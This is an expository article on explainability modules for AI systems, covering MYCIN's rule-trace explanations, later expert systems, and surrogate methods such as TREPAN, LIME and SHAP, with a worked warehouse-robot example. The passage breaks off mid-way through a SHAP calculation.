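# Explainability modules: how a component beside a learning system lets operators inspect its actions and what it has learned

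## What an explainability module is

An explainability module is a component of an AI system that uses a learned program's records or internal workings to answer people's questions. It sits beside the learning engine, the trained part of the system that chooses the outputs or actions. According to an introductory brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the purpose of explainability work is to let operators check that a system works as intended and get an explanation when it does something unexpected.

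The idea is older than today's machine learning. MYCIN, a medical advice program of the 1970s, could show a doctor the rules behind its advice because people had written those rules by hand. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from a great many numerical parameters set during training, which *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) calls "virtually incomprehensible for humans". An explainability module has to translate them into a form people can understand.

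### Training, reward and policy

Suppose a scheduling program routes a bin-carrying warehouse robot through aisle 7 to the packing station. At the entrance to the aisle, the robot turns away and goes by aisle 9 instead, which takes forty seconds longer. The floor supervisor sees this on a screen and wants to know what happened.

The robot steers by a neural network that its developers trained with reinforcement learning. They chose a reward, a number that the training program computes from what the robot does, for example 100 points for a delivery, minus 1 for every second on the way and minus 500 for a collision. They wrote no instructions for blocked aisles. In a simulated warehouse, the network at first steered more or less at random. After each batch of runs, the training program adjusted the network's parameters slightly to make actions that had led to more reward more likely. After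 many thousands of runs, the developers had a policy, a rule held in the network's parameters that picks an action in each situation. Blakeman and Mareschal (2022) note in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* that the sequences of actions such a policy produces can be long and hard for people to understand.

The reward defines success in training, but it does not determine what the network learns to rely on. A policy with few collisions may be responding to pallets in the aisle, or to something else that was usually there when the pallets were. As long as the two appear together, a policy that responds to either one earns the same reward.

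### The four parts

To explain the detour, a module needs some access to the learning engine, and the kind of access limits what it can explain. With only inputs and outputs, it can give the policy an altered scene and check whether the action changes, but it can't see the steps in between. Logs add a history: sensor readings, actions, and perhaps the scores the policy gave to the actions it didn't choose, if the developers saved them. The fullest access is to activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input, but these are also the hardest to interpret. Because a module can't explain information it never receives, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) routes all of a robot's information through the unit that builds the explanations.

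The second part is an interpretable method, a procedure that converts this material into something a person can follow. It might fit a short list of rules to the robot's past choices, or score how much each sensor input contributed to the turn (a feature attribution). Researchers disagree about how much a method must deliver before its output counts as an explanation. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026), a review of 105 studies, requires an explanation of behaviour to name the features that mattered, at least one reason, and the steps of behaviour that followed. A bare log or a ranking of input features doesn't qualify, since the reader still has to work out the connection. Only 24 of the studies met the review's definition of a system that explains itself at runtime, and many of those described a concept or a proof of concept.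 Much of the field is more lenient, and feature rankings remain among its most common tools.

The module also keeps records, because people often ask about an action afterwards. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) describes a robot architecture that saves every change in the robot's state variables and the result of each step it executes. Storing everything in raw form is rarely practical. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) points out that raw video would be bulky and hard to search, and proposes summaries in ordinary language and a search that can handle questions such as "what was different this time?"

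The last part is an interface that takes questions, which matters because the person asking seldom knows which component to ask about. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) built all four parts into an add-on for a household robot without changing the robot's other software. The add-on collects event messages, applies a different explanation method to each of five components, and accepts questions as vague as "What happened?" The team staged 20 situations, including an obstacle that blocked the way and moving obstacles that forced a new route, and gathered 180 explanations. The add-on identified the true cause in 97% of cases, against 73% for a single language model that received all the same logs. These results come from one robot in one studio apartment, and three of the paper's authors marked the answers, though without knowing which system had produced each one. Programmers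 had also written much of the software being explained, such as the routine for asking people for help. Logs from such software can record a fault explicitly, but the warehouse robot's policy provides no such record.

### Four questions about one detour

The supervisor could be asking any of four things about aisle 7.

An operator who asks *Why did it turn off?* wants to know the cause of one action. A good answer might point to the decisive part of the camera image.

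*Why did it not wait for the aisle to clear?* The answer to this question has to compare two actions and explain why one scored higher. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that every explanation answers a why-question of this sort, with a comparison stated or implied, as Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) recount in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*. The answer can change completely depending on which alternative is implied, even when the robot's action is the same. The answer to "Why go round rather than wait?" may be the penalty for lost seconds, while the answer to "Why aisle 9 rather than aisle 8?" may be traffic.

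*What would it do if the object were a person?* The module has to run the policy, or a model of it, on an altered scene, because the event never took place and no log contains the answer. The answer is unusually easy to check because staff can stage the scene and watch.

*What has it learned to treat as a blocked aisle?* This question is about a concept, meaning a property that the network represents internally and that people find meaningful or can learn to use. An operator might ask whether the robot's version of "blocked aisle" covers a puddle or a strip of yellow tape, or whether the network has a single such concept at all. Behavioural tests give hints, but showing that the network represents the property requires access to its activations.

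*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) offers buyers and builders a checklist that covers the first three questions and adds refinements such as "how to still be?", which asks what could change without altering the outcome. It has no separate item for the question about concepts, which would fall under how the system works in general. The scoresheet is modelled on IEEE P7001, a transparency standard that sets levels of explanation for end users. A system reaches level 1 by providing general information about itself, level 3 by answering "why?" in specific cases, and level 4 by answering "what if?"

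Researchers also distinguish local explanations, which cover one decision, from global explanations, which cover the whole model. The detour at aisle 7 calls for a local explanation. A firm deciding whether to buy fifty of these robots needs a global one, which gives less detail about any particular trip.

### The people who ask

An operator runs or supervises the system, or investigates what it did. Developers, auditors and the people whom the robot affects come with other questions. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying for whom, and they distinguish six roles. In the warehouse the roles might fall out like this:

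| Role | In the warehouse | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Engineer at the robot's maker | What in the training produced these detours, and how can we change it? |
| Operator | Floor supervisor | Why did it turn off, and do I need to step in? |
| Executor | Manager who decides whether the robots stay in service | Can we rely on them during tonight's shift? |
| Decision-subject | Worker who waits for the bin | Why is mine late, and can I get that changed? |
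| Data-subject | Worker whose recorded movements went into the training data | What did my data contribute, and what happens if I withdraw it? |
| Examiner | Safety inspector after a collision | What did the robot do that day, and would it have acted differently in a clear aisle? |

In this scheme, "operator" has a narrower meaning than usual. The operator gives the system inputs and receives its outputs, while the executor makes the decision. One person can hold both roles, and a floor supervisor often will.

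Examiners make the heaviest demands on the store of records. Tomsett and colleagues require that an explanation produced later be identical to the one the system would have given at the time. For a robot that keeps learning on the job, this means saving old versions of the policy as well as the events, and they expect that to be expensive. They also note that people's interests can conflict. For example, a lender may not want a loan applicant to understand the scoring model well enough to game it.

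People also need different amounts of detail about the same incident. Beaudouin and colleagues imagine a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to hear at once that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can take over. A crash investigator needs a detailed account of how the car's systems failed, which would overwhelm the driver. Still, each kind of answer should not be tied to a job title. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews by Hoffman and others in which people moved between viewpoints, including those of roles they did not hold.

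### Where explanations come from, and how they go wrong

An interpretable model, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree, needs no separate explanation because a person can follow how it works. For a model that people cannot follow, a separate method can produce a post hoc explanation after training. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants developers to choose interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. She argues that a post hoc explanation that matched the original model completely could replace it, so any explanation that does not make the model redundant must be wrong somewhere, and users cannot tell where.

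That is a good argument for rule lists in a courtroom, but it helps less with a network that steers from camera images. A fully readable substitute for such a network is hard to find, so an explainability module relies heavily on post hoc methods. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat the label "interpretable" as a claim that needs checking, and give the example of attention weights. Researchers had taken these internal scores to show which words a language network relied on, until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

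Many post hoc methods fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one, either for all inputs or only for those near one case. The obvious measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same output as the original. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) measures fidelity against the original model's outputs, so a surrogate that copies the original's mistakes raises its score. Fidelity is different from faithfulness, which means that an explanation reports what actually produced the output, and from plausibility, which means that it convinces people, whether or not it is true.

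The warehouse shows how far fidelity and faithfulness can come apart. Suppose that lorries unload beside aisle 7, that staff open the dock door for them, and that they park the pallets in the aisle. The policy has learned to turn off whenever daylight from the open door falls on the floor. It ignores the pallets. A surrogate fitted to 1,000 approaches yields the rule "turns off if there is a pallet in the aisle". The approaches divide as follows:

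| | Door open | Door shut |
|---|---|---|
| Pallet in the aisle | 190 | 12 |
| Aisle clear | 8 | 790 |

The policy turns in the 198 cases with the door open, and the surrogate predicts a turn in the 202 cases with a pallet. They disagree in 12 + 8 = 20 cases, so the surrogate's fidelity is 98%, but it wrongly attributes the turns to the pallet. A supervisor who believes this explanation will expect the robot to go round a pallet left out overnight, and the robot will drive straight at it.

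Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity, always matching the model's output, and still cite an input the model does not use. For example, suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. They also tested whether such explanations mislead people, using a classifier for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. Each of 41 law students saw either the classifier or one of three explanations of it, all with fidelity above 97%. Of those who saw the classifier, 9.1% said they would trust it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that cited past jail terms and missed court dates instead of race and gender. The groups averaged about ten people, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

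An explanation can also wrongly suggest that a system relies on a particular feature. Rudin describes how journalists at ProPublica fitted a model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so such a model could fit the scores well even if COMPAS did not depend on race beyond those correlations.

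### Two tests

An explanation therefore has two tests to pass. Is it true of the machine? And does it help the person who asked?

Success on one is no evidence of success on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the grounds for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although every explanation was false. Conversely, a complete printout of the robot's activations at aisle 7 would be accurate, but the supervisor would learn nothing from it.

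So each test needs its own evidence. For the first, Winikoff and colleagues recommend changing the supposed cause and checking whether the behaviour changes. Shutting the dock door with a pallet still in the aisle would expose the false rule in one trial. Researchers can also plant a known cause and check whether the module finds it, as Love and colleagues did with their household robot. They left user studies for later.

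The second test has people perform a task. Experimenters can ask them to predict the robot's next move or find a fault, which tests their mental model, or their understanding of how the system works. Measuring overreliance, which is when an explanation makes people accept wrong outputs, is also useful. Asking people whether they feel they understand is a poor substitute, since the law students readily came to trust a classifier even though people who had seen its rules rejected it.

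Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be faithful for every input, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, on which task and for which inputs. The pallet rule would be good enough for the day shift by that standard, as long as the supervisor knew that it fails when the dock door is shut.

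## Explanation programs in expert systems, 1973 to the 1990s

The false pallet rule could arise because the surrogate was separate from the policy. MYCIN, by contrast, explained its actions using the rules it ran on. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from human specialists, and a team at Stanford University built it to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend drugs. A doctor who asked for an explanation read an English translation of the same rule that the program was running. MYCIN did not learn from data, so it had no learning engine, but it had a separate component for answering questions. That component had access to the rules, a method for translating them, a record of each consultation and an interface.

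### A debugging command

The explanation component began as a convenience for programmers. Edward Shortliffe, who was writing his dissertation on MYCIN, added a command called RULE that displayed the rule behind the program's current question. The rule appeared in LISP, the system's programming language. According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team saw at its weekly research meetings that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor. The first journal article on MYCIN, in 1973, described no explanation ability beyond displaying the rule.

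In the same year Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, argued that specialists could improve such a program only if it identified the steps and facts behind its conclusions. RULE did not do this fully because it showed one rule at a time. Over the next two years Randall Davis, another member of the Stanford team, changed the command's name from RULE to WHY, added a second command, HOW, and gave the program a record that linked the rules.

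### Rules, templates and the history tree

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977, describes how the finished version worked. MYCIN's rules were composed from a library of 60 primitive functions, each with an English template whose blanks the program filled in. Rule 009, a short LISP expression, appears on the doctor's screen as a statement that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and spherical, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The .8 is a certainty factor, the strength of belief in the conclusion if the premise is definitely true. Because the templates belonged to the functions, the program could translate a new rule without anyone having to write or update a description of it.

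The rule interpreter, the part of MYCIN that applied the rules, worked backwards from a goal. To find out what an organism was, it looked up the rules that drew conclusions about identity and tested their premises. When a premise depended on an unknown fact, establishing that fact became a subgoal, which the interpreter pursued through further rules or by putting a question to the doctor. The history tree recorded all of this. Each node held a goal, any question asked, the rules tried, and the reason for each rule that failed. Part of one tree runs as follows:

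- Goal: the identity of organism 1. Asked question 7; Rule 009 failed, Rule 003 succeeded.
  - Goal: its gram stain. Asked question 11.
  - Goal: its category. Rule 037 succeeded.
    - Goal: whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Asked question 15.

WHY moved up this tree from a question to the goal it served, and HOW moved down it from a conclusion to the reasons for it. This part of the component answered questions during a consultation, and Scott and colleagues called it the reasoning status checker.

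### Question 15

Their published example starts at the bottom of the tree, where MYCIN asks whether the infection was hospital-acquired. The doctor types WHY. The program first restates the question, to show how it has interpreted the one-word command, and replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then prints Rule 037 with the premises in two groups. Three are already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). One, that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, is still open. If it is true, there is evidence of strength .8 that the organism belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae*, the family that includes *E. coli*. The rule also supports a second conclusion, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, with strength .1, which the program prints last.

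When the doctor types WHY a second time, MYCIN moves up one level and explains that the category matters because Rule 003 uses it to identify the organism. The doctor then types HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN established that the organism was facultative. The program cites Rule 027, which gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic. When the doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

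The answer to HOW 1.3 shows that "facultative", which the first WHY answer listed among the established facts, had a certainty of only .8. Rule 037 gives its conclusion a certainty of .8 when the premise is definitely true, so the conclusion here deserves less. A doctor who stopped after the first WHY would have read an accurate account of the rule but could still have been too confident in the conclusion.

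The rest of the component, the general question answerer, accepted questions in ordinary English during or after the consultation. It processed language crudely, using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and roughly 50 sentence patterns, and doctors had to name the organism or culture they were asking about. After classifying a question, it called a "specialist", a routine that answered only that type.

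The specialist for "Why did you rule out streptococcus?" retrieved every rule that could have concluded streptococcus and checked the history tree to see what had stopped it. In the published case the only such rule was Rule 033, which required a spherical organism, and this one was a rod. MYCIN could answer this question from records alone, and it is the same kind of question as the warehouse supervisor's "Why did it not wait?" A doctor who asked how the program knew that an organism was *E. coli* saw a running total: .3 from an answer she had given, .47 after Rule 021, .55 after Rule 084 and .74 after Rule 003.

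Doctors could also ask about the rules in general. When asked "How do you decide that an organism might be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*?", the program summarised what the relevant rules had in common (most used the site of the culture, the gram stain and the organism's shape) and offered to print the rules. It accepted five types of question about a consultation, but not questions about what MYCIN would have concluded from different facts.

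### Finding faulty rules

Davis built on these commands in TEIRESIAS, the program he wrote for his thesis to help specialists correct and extend the rules. A specialist who disagreed with a diagnosis could ask HOW MYCIN had reached it, ask HOW again about each premise, and continue down the tree until they found a bad rule or a wrong answer. The summaries of what a group of rules had in common came from the same work. Davis called them rule models, generated them automatically, and used them mainly when specialists were adding new knowledge. For example, a new rule about *Pseudomonas* that left out the gram stain would stand out against such a model.

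*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) reports that people who had not written MYCIN's rules had difficulty modifying them. They could use the trace to find the right rule, but it did not show what the rule's author had been trying to achieve.

By the early 1980s the project had settled on five purposes for explanation: to let people understand the system's knowledge and reasoning, help builders debug it, educate users, make the system acceptable to users and managers, and persuade users that its conclusions are correct. A false explanation can still persuade users, but it can't help builders debug the system. The project's history ties persuasion to understanding, on the grounds that doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on the advice. The two purposes are reasonably compatible when the trace is faithful, since a doctor who reads a bad rule can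 refuse to be persuaded by it.

### What the rules left out

In 1979 and 1980 the group held a seminar on questions that MYCIN had answered badly. Many of the answers failed because the rules connected evidence to conclusions without the knowledge that justified the connection. William Clancey had run into this problem when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), he gives the example of a rule about an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug binds in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. The rule includes none of this, so MYCIN could cite it but not explain the reason for it. A doctor who knows the reason can break the rule when the infection might kill the child and stained teeth are the lesser harm.

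Even what the rules did contain could mislead a reader. Rule 535 links alcoholism to certain causes of bacterial meningitis, and one of its premises is that the patient is over 17. The rule's author added this premise because children are presumably not alcoholics, but in a printed trace the age looks like medical evidence.

MYCIN could not explain the order in which it worked either. Rule 543, on patients who take steroids, lists "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial", so the interpreter checks for meningitis before asking whether the infection is bacterial. The rule's author had put a diagnostic plan into the order of the clauses, which the explanation templates could not translate. The order of the rules themselves had no medical rationale, because the interpreter tried them by number and they were numbered in the order people had entered them. If MYCIN asked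 about alcohol before steroids, a student might think it was following up a suspicion, when it was only trying the rules in numerical order.

Clancey found that specialists often could not readily supply the missing reasons. Doctors who followed a rule every day could be slow and tentative when he asked them to justify it. He also warned that a justification can help the person who asked without being true, and so pass only one of the two tests from the previous section. For example, medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited that account, but it still helps students recall the association.

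The seminar also found that answers took no account of who was asking or what had come before. MYCIN kept little track of the dialogue, so users had to restate the subject in each question, and a simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (1982), accept that MYCIN accurately described part of its reasoning, but note that a user who wanted the overall argument had to display every rule and piece it together. Users could add a number to WHY to get a summary of several steps, but they seldom did.

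Their own prototype gave every concept in a chain of causes a complexity score. The user rated her expertise from 1 to 10, and the program mentioned the concepts whose scores lay between that rating and a limit two points higher. For example, one chain led from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones. At expertise 3, the program included only the concepts scored 3 to 5 and the two ends of the chain, so it displayed that the overactive gland causes high blood calcium, which causes stones. A request for more detail raised the limit to 7 and added the breakdown of bone (scored 6) and calcium in the urine (scored 7). Users had to rate themselves, and the knowledge-base builders had to assign all the scores by hand, but the program could use the same stored chain to give a novice a short answer and a specialist a biochemical one.

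### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

Clancey's main repair was to rebuild MYCIN's knowledge as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the diagnostic plan separate from the medical facts. Its meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules, did not mention any disease. One directed the program to pursue the unusual causes of its current hypothesis. To apply this meta-rule to bacterial meningitis, the program used a list of the disease's unusual causes from a separate classification of diseases. Because the plan was written down, an explanation could include it, for example by stating that the program was asking a question because it had turned to the unusual causes.

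The rebuilding took many hours with the people who wrote the original rules, who had to work out what their clauses were for. It also made translation harder, because a meta-rule in plain English is too abstract to help a doctor with a particular patient. NEOMYCIN's explanation code therefore had to combine the general plan with the specific case. That work was still raising research questions when the project's history was written.

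To supply the missing causes, Clancey wrote a program that took 40 of MYCIN's rules on bacterial meningitis and restated their premises as steps in a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and produces symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and lowers the patient's resistance. This is a far better answer for a student than the bare rule. But MYCIN had gone straight from alcoholism to a list of bacteria, without going through those steps, and someone had added the causal explanation afterwards to justify the rule.

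Clancey considered making the system reason through the steps but decided that this would often be inappropriate, because a doctor usually can't confirm how the organism entered the body and tends to infer it from the diagnosis. So although adding reasons improved an explanation, the explanation could then go beyond what the program had done.

William Swartout's XPLAIN recorded the reasons for an advice program's behavior while the program was being written. Swartout wanted better explanations from the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of a heart drug. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes his design. XPLAIN had a model of the causal facts of the domain and a set of principles for acting on them. An automatic programmer used both to write the advice program, breaking abstract goals into more specific ones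 until it reached basic operations. It saved every step of this refinement in a tree, and another component turned parts of the tree into English.

If the automatic programmer had written the tetracycline rule, it would have combined a fact from the model (the drug stains children's teeth) with a principle (avoid drugs with undesirable effects) to produce a check on the patient's age. When asked about the check, the system could have truthfully cited the staining, because that was the reason the check existed. The method requires a domain whose causes and principles people can write out in full beforehand.

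Later designers deliberately separated explanation from problem solving. People who explain a solution leave out many of the steps they took and may add arguments that had no part in finding it, and Wick and Thompson's REX, from 1992, worked on the same basis. It took a filtered set of clues from the expert system's reasoning and built a new account around them from its own store of explanatory knowledge. Such an account may be easier to follow, but the reader can no longer assume that the expert system performed each step in it.

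### Evidence from doctors and auditors

The MYCIN team assumed early on that doctors would insist on explanations. Teach and Shortliffe tested this assumption in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981) by asking 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, with a mean of 1.42, followed by portability at 1.14. The demand that the system never make an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, so these doctors were more willing to accept errors than unexplained advice.

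The doctors were not a representative sample of the profession. Eighty-five had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41% who replied to a mailing to 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians. Teach and Shortliffe concede that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole country, though they expected a national survey to give similar results. The larger weakness is that the doctors rated how much they wanted explanations without using one, so the survey could not show whether an explanation would have improved their decisions.

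*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which 20 practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The system offered traces of its inference steps, justifications that gave the grounds for a step, and strategy explanations that described the overall plan. These three types closely match the explanations MYCIN had and those Clancey found it lacked. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their attitudes most.

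The experiment had a small sample of twenty auditors and measured changes in their beliefs, which fall under acceptance and persuasion among the project's five purposes. Ye and Johnson expect the findings to hold in other fields that resemble auditing, where decisions rest on judgement, have serious consequences and can't readily be verified. Greater acceptance is a benefit when the advice is good, but in such fields a persuasive explanation of bad advice could do a good deal of harm by encouraging overreliance. The auditors responded most to justification, which had been the type of explanation furthest from MYCIN's actual working and is the easiest to supply without consulting the program's reasoning.

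Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, wrote that the potential benefits of explanations were still poorly understood. Arnold, Herbert and colleagues, in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, criticised earlier studies for relying on simulated systems that generally gave explanations only after a recommendation, which excluded questions like WHY during a consultation. Lacave and Díez found in 2004 that most expert systems of the time explained themselves less well than MYCIN had.

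### Why the trace could be trusted

A trace from MYCIN was faithful by construction, because the templates translated the same rule that the interpreter ran, and the history tree recorded each attempt as it happened. Nobody had to test whether the organism's shape had counted towards its category, because the interpreter could not have applied Rule 037 without it. This did not guarantee that the rules were medically correct.

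It also had a gap, because the specialists could not read the interpreter's code. Scott and colleagues built their own knowledge of how the interpreter worked into the specialists, such as the conditions under which it would skip a rule. If a programmer had changed those conditions without updating the specialists, MYCIN would have kept giving fluent answers about skipped rules, some of them false.

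Learned systems removed the basis for the guarantee. MYCIN's programmers had named each parameter before the program ran, but training sets a neural network's weights (the numerical parameters that connect its units) without giving any of them a meaning. An engineer can log every number the network computes, and the log will be as complete as any history tree, but no template can translate a weight of 0.37 into an explanation. An agent can still keep a log much like MYCIN's if programmers write out its beliefs and goals by name. In the 1990s, researchers tried to extract rules from trained networks. An extracted rule is a surrogate, so someone has to measure how closely it matches the network.

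## Explaining the predictions of trained models, from the 1990s

Many early methods for extracting rules worked only on neural networks with a particular architecture or training procedure. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* removed this restriction with TREPAN, a program that sends inputs to a network, records the outputs, and grows a decision tree that imitates them. Because TREPAN treats the network as a black box, it could also work on other kinds of learned model, and researchers have since fitted similar trees to the policies of agents.

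### A tree grown from a network's answers

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that leads to an output. Each test divides the examples, so programs that grow trees from a fixed set have few examples left for choosing the tests near the bottom. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating new inputs and running the network on them.

TREPAN first replaces the label of each training example with the network's output. It then expands the tree at the point where another test could most improve fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree matches the network. Each point's score is the share of cases that reach it × (1 − fidelity there). For example, a point that 30% of cases reach, with 80% fidelity, scores 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. TREPAN would expand it before a point that 5% of cases reach, with 50% fidelity, which scores 0.025. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each test, and a test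 can take the form "at least 2 of these 3 conditions hold". Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 tests to keep them readable.

They tried TREPAN on four problems and compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data:

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
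| Promoters (DNA sequences that start gene activity) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the promoters, the tree and the network disagreed in one case in seven, and in those cases the tree can't explain the network's output. TREPAN's trees were small, though, with 10 tests on protein-coding DNA compared with 155 for C4.5. Craven and Shavlik used size as a stand-in for comprehensibility and did not ask anyone to read the trees.

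Another advantage of the made-up inputs is that they can include combinations of features that are rare in the data, because TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately. The false pallet rule had high fidelity because the pallet or the open door was present without the other in only 20 of the 1,000 logged approaches. If a program drew the two features independently at the same rates, this would happen in about 320 of 1,000 made-up approaches, and the pallet rule would be wrong in every one. This only works if the developers thought to list daylight as a feature.

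### LIME: imitating the model near one case

A tree with 15 tests can't imitate a large image classifier on every possible photograph. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set an easier target. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), fits a surrogate that has to match the classifier only near the case someone is asking about. It works as follows:

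1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make altered copies by removing random selections of these parts (deleting words or greying out patches).
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
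5. Select a small number K of parts that best account for the outputs, and fit a linear model that gives each of them a weight.

The operator sees the K parts, with positive weights for those that favour the output and negative weights for those that count against it. Formally, LIME looks for the explanation

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

Here f is the classifier, g is a candidate surrogate and πₓ is the closeness weight. L measures how badly g imitates f near the case x. It is the sum, over all the copies, of the squared difference between the outputs of f and g multiplied by the copy's weight. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to zero if g uses up to K parts and to infinity if it uses more. An exact search would take too long, so step 5 finds an approximate solution.

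Suppose the warehouse module runs LIME on the camera image from aisle 7. Greying out the pallet leaves the probability of a turn unchanged, while greying out the patch of daylight brings it close to zero. LIME correctly gives the daylight a large weight and the pallet almost none. But if the pallet is standing in the daylight and one patch covers both, LIME can't separate their effects. Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", whose predictions no selection of patches could explain. LIME's linear model can also fail when the classifier's output changes in a complicated way even among images close to the one being explained.

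Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested whether LIME was faithful by applying it to classifiers that people could already read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words.

They also tested whether explanations help people notice a bad classifier. They trained one to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that there was snow behind every wolf and behind none of the huskies. On 60 more photographs, it answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise. They showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight outputs were correct, and the errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered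 the same questions again:

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The sample was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have spotted the snow simply because they had a second look. The fault was also easy for LIME to expose, because snow fills whole patches and is clearly not part of a wolf.

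Another of their experiments compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects. It relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them from the atheism group. The second, trained without many of these words, scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Paid online workers with no expertise in machine learning could generally identify the second as the better classifier by comparing explanations, although the first had scored higher on the held-out posts.

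LIME's reliance on random copies is a weakness because a different set can produce a different explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this because it gives distant copies little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) contradicts this by identifying sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations that users should not overlook.

### SHAP: dividing a prediction among its inputs

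LIME's weights don't have to add up to a particular total. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted scores that did, so they used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the players are the features and the payout is the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction, as *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes it.

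Take a model with two features, A and B. It outputs 10 with neither feature, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both. The question is how to divide the 50 points between 10 and 60. The Shapley value adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
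| Average | **30** | **20** |

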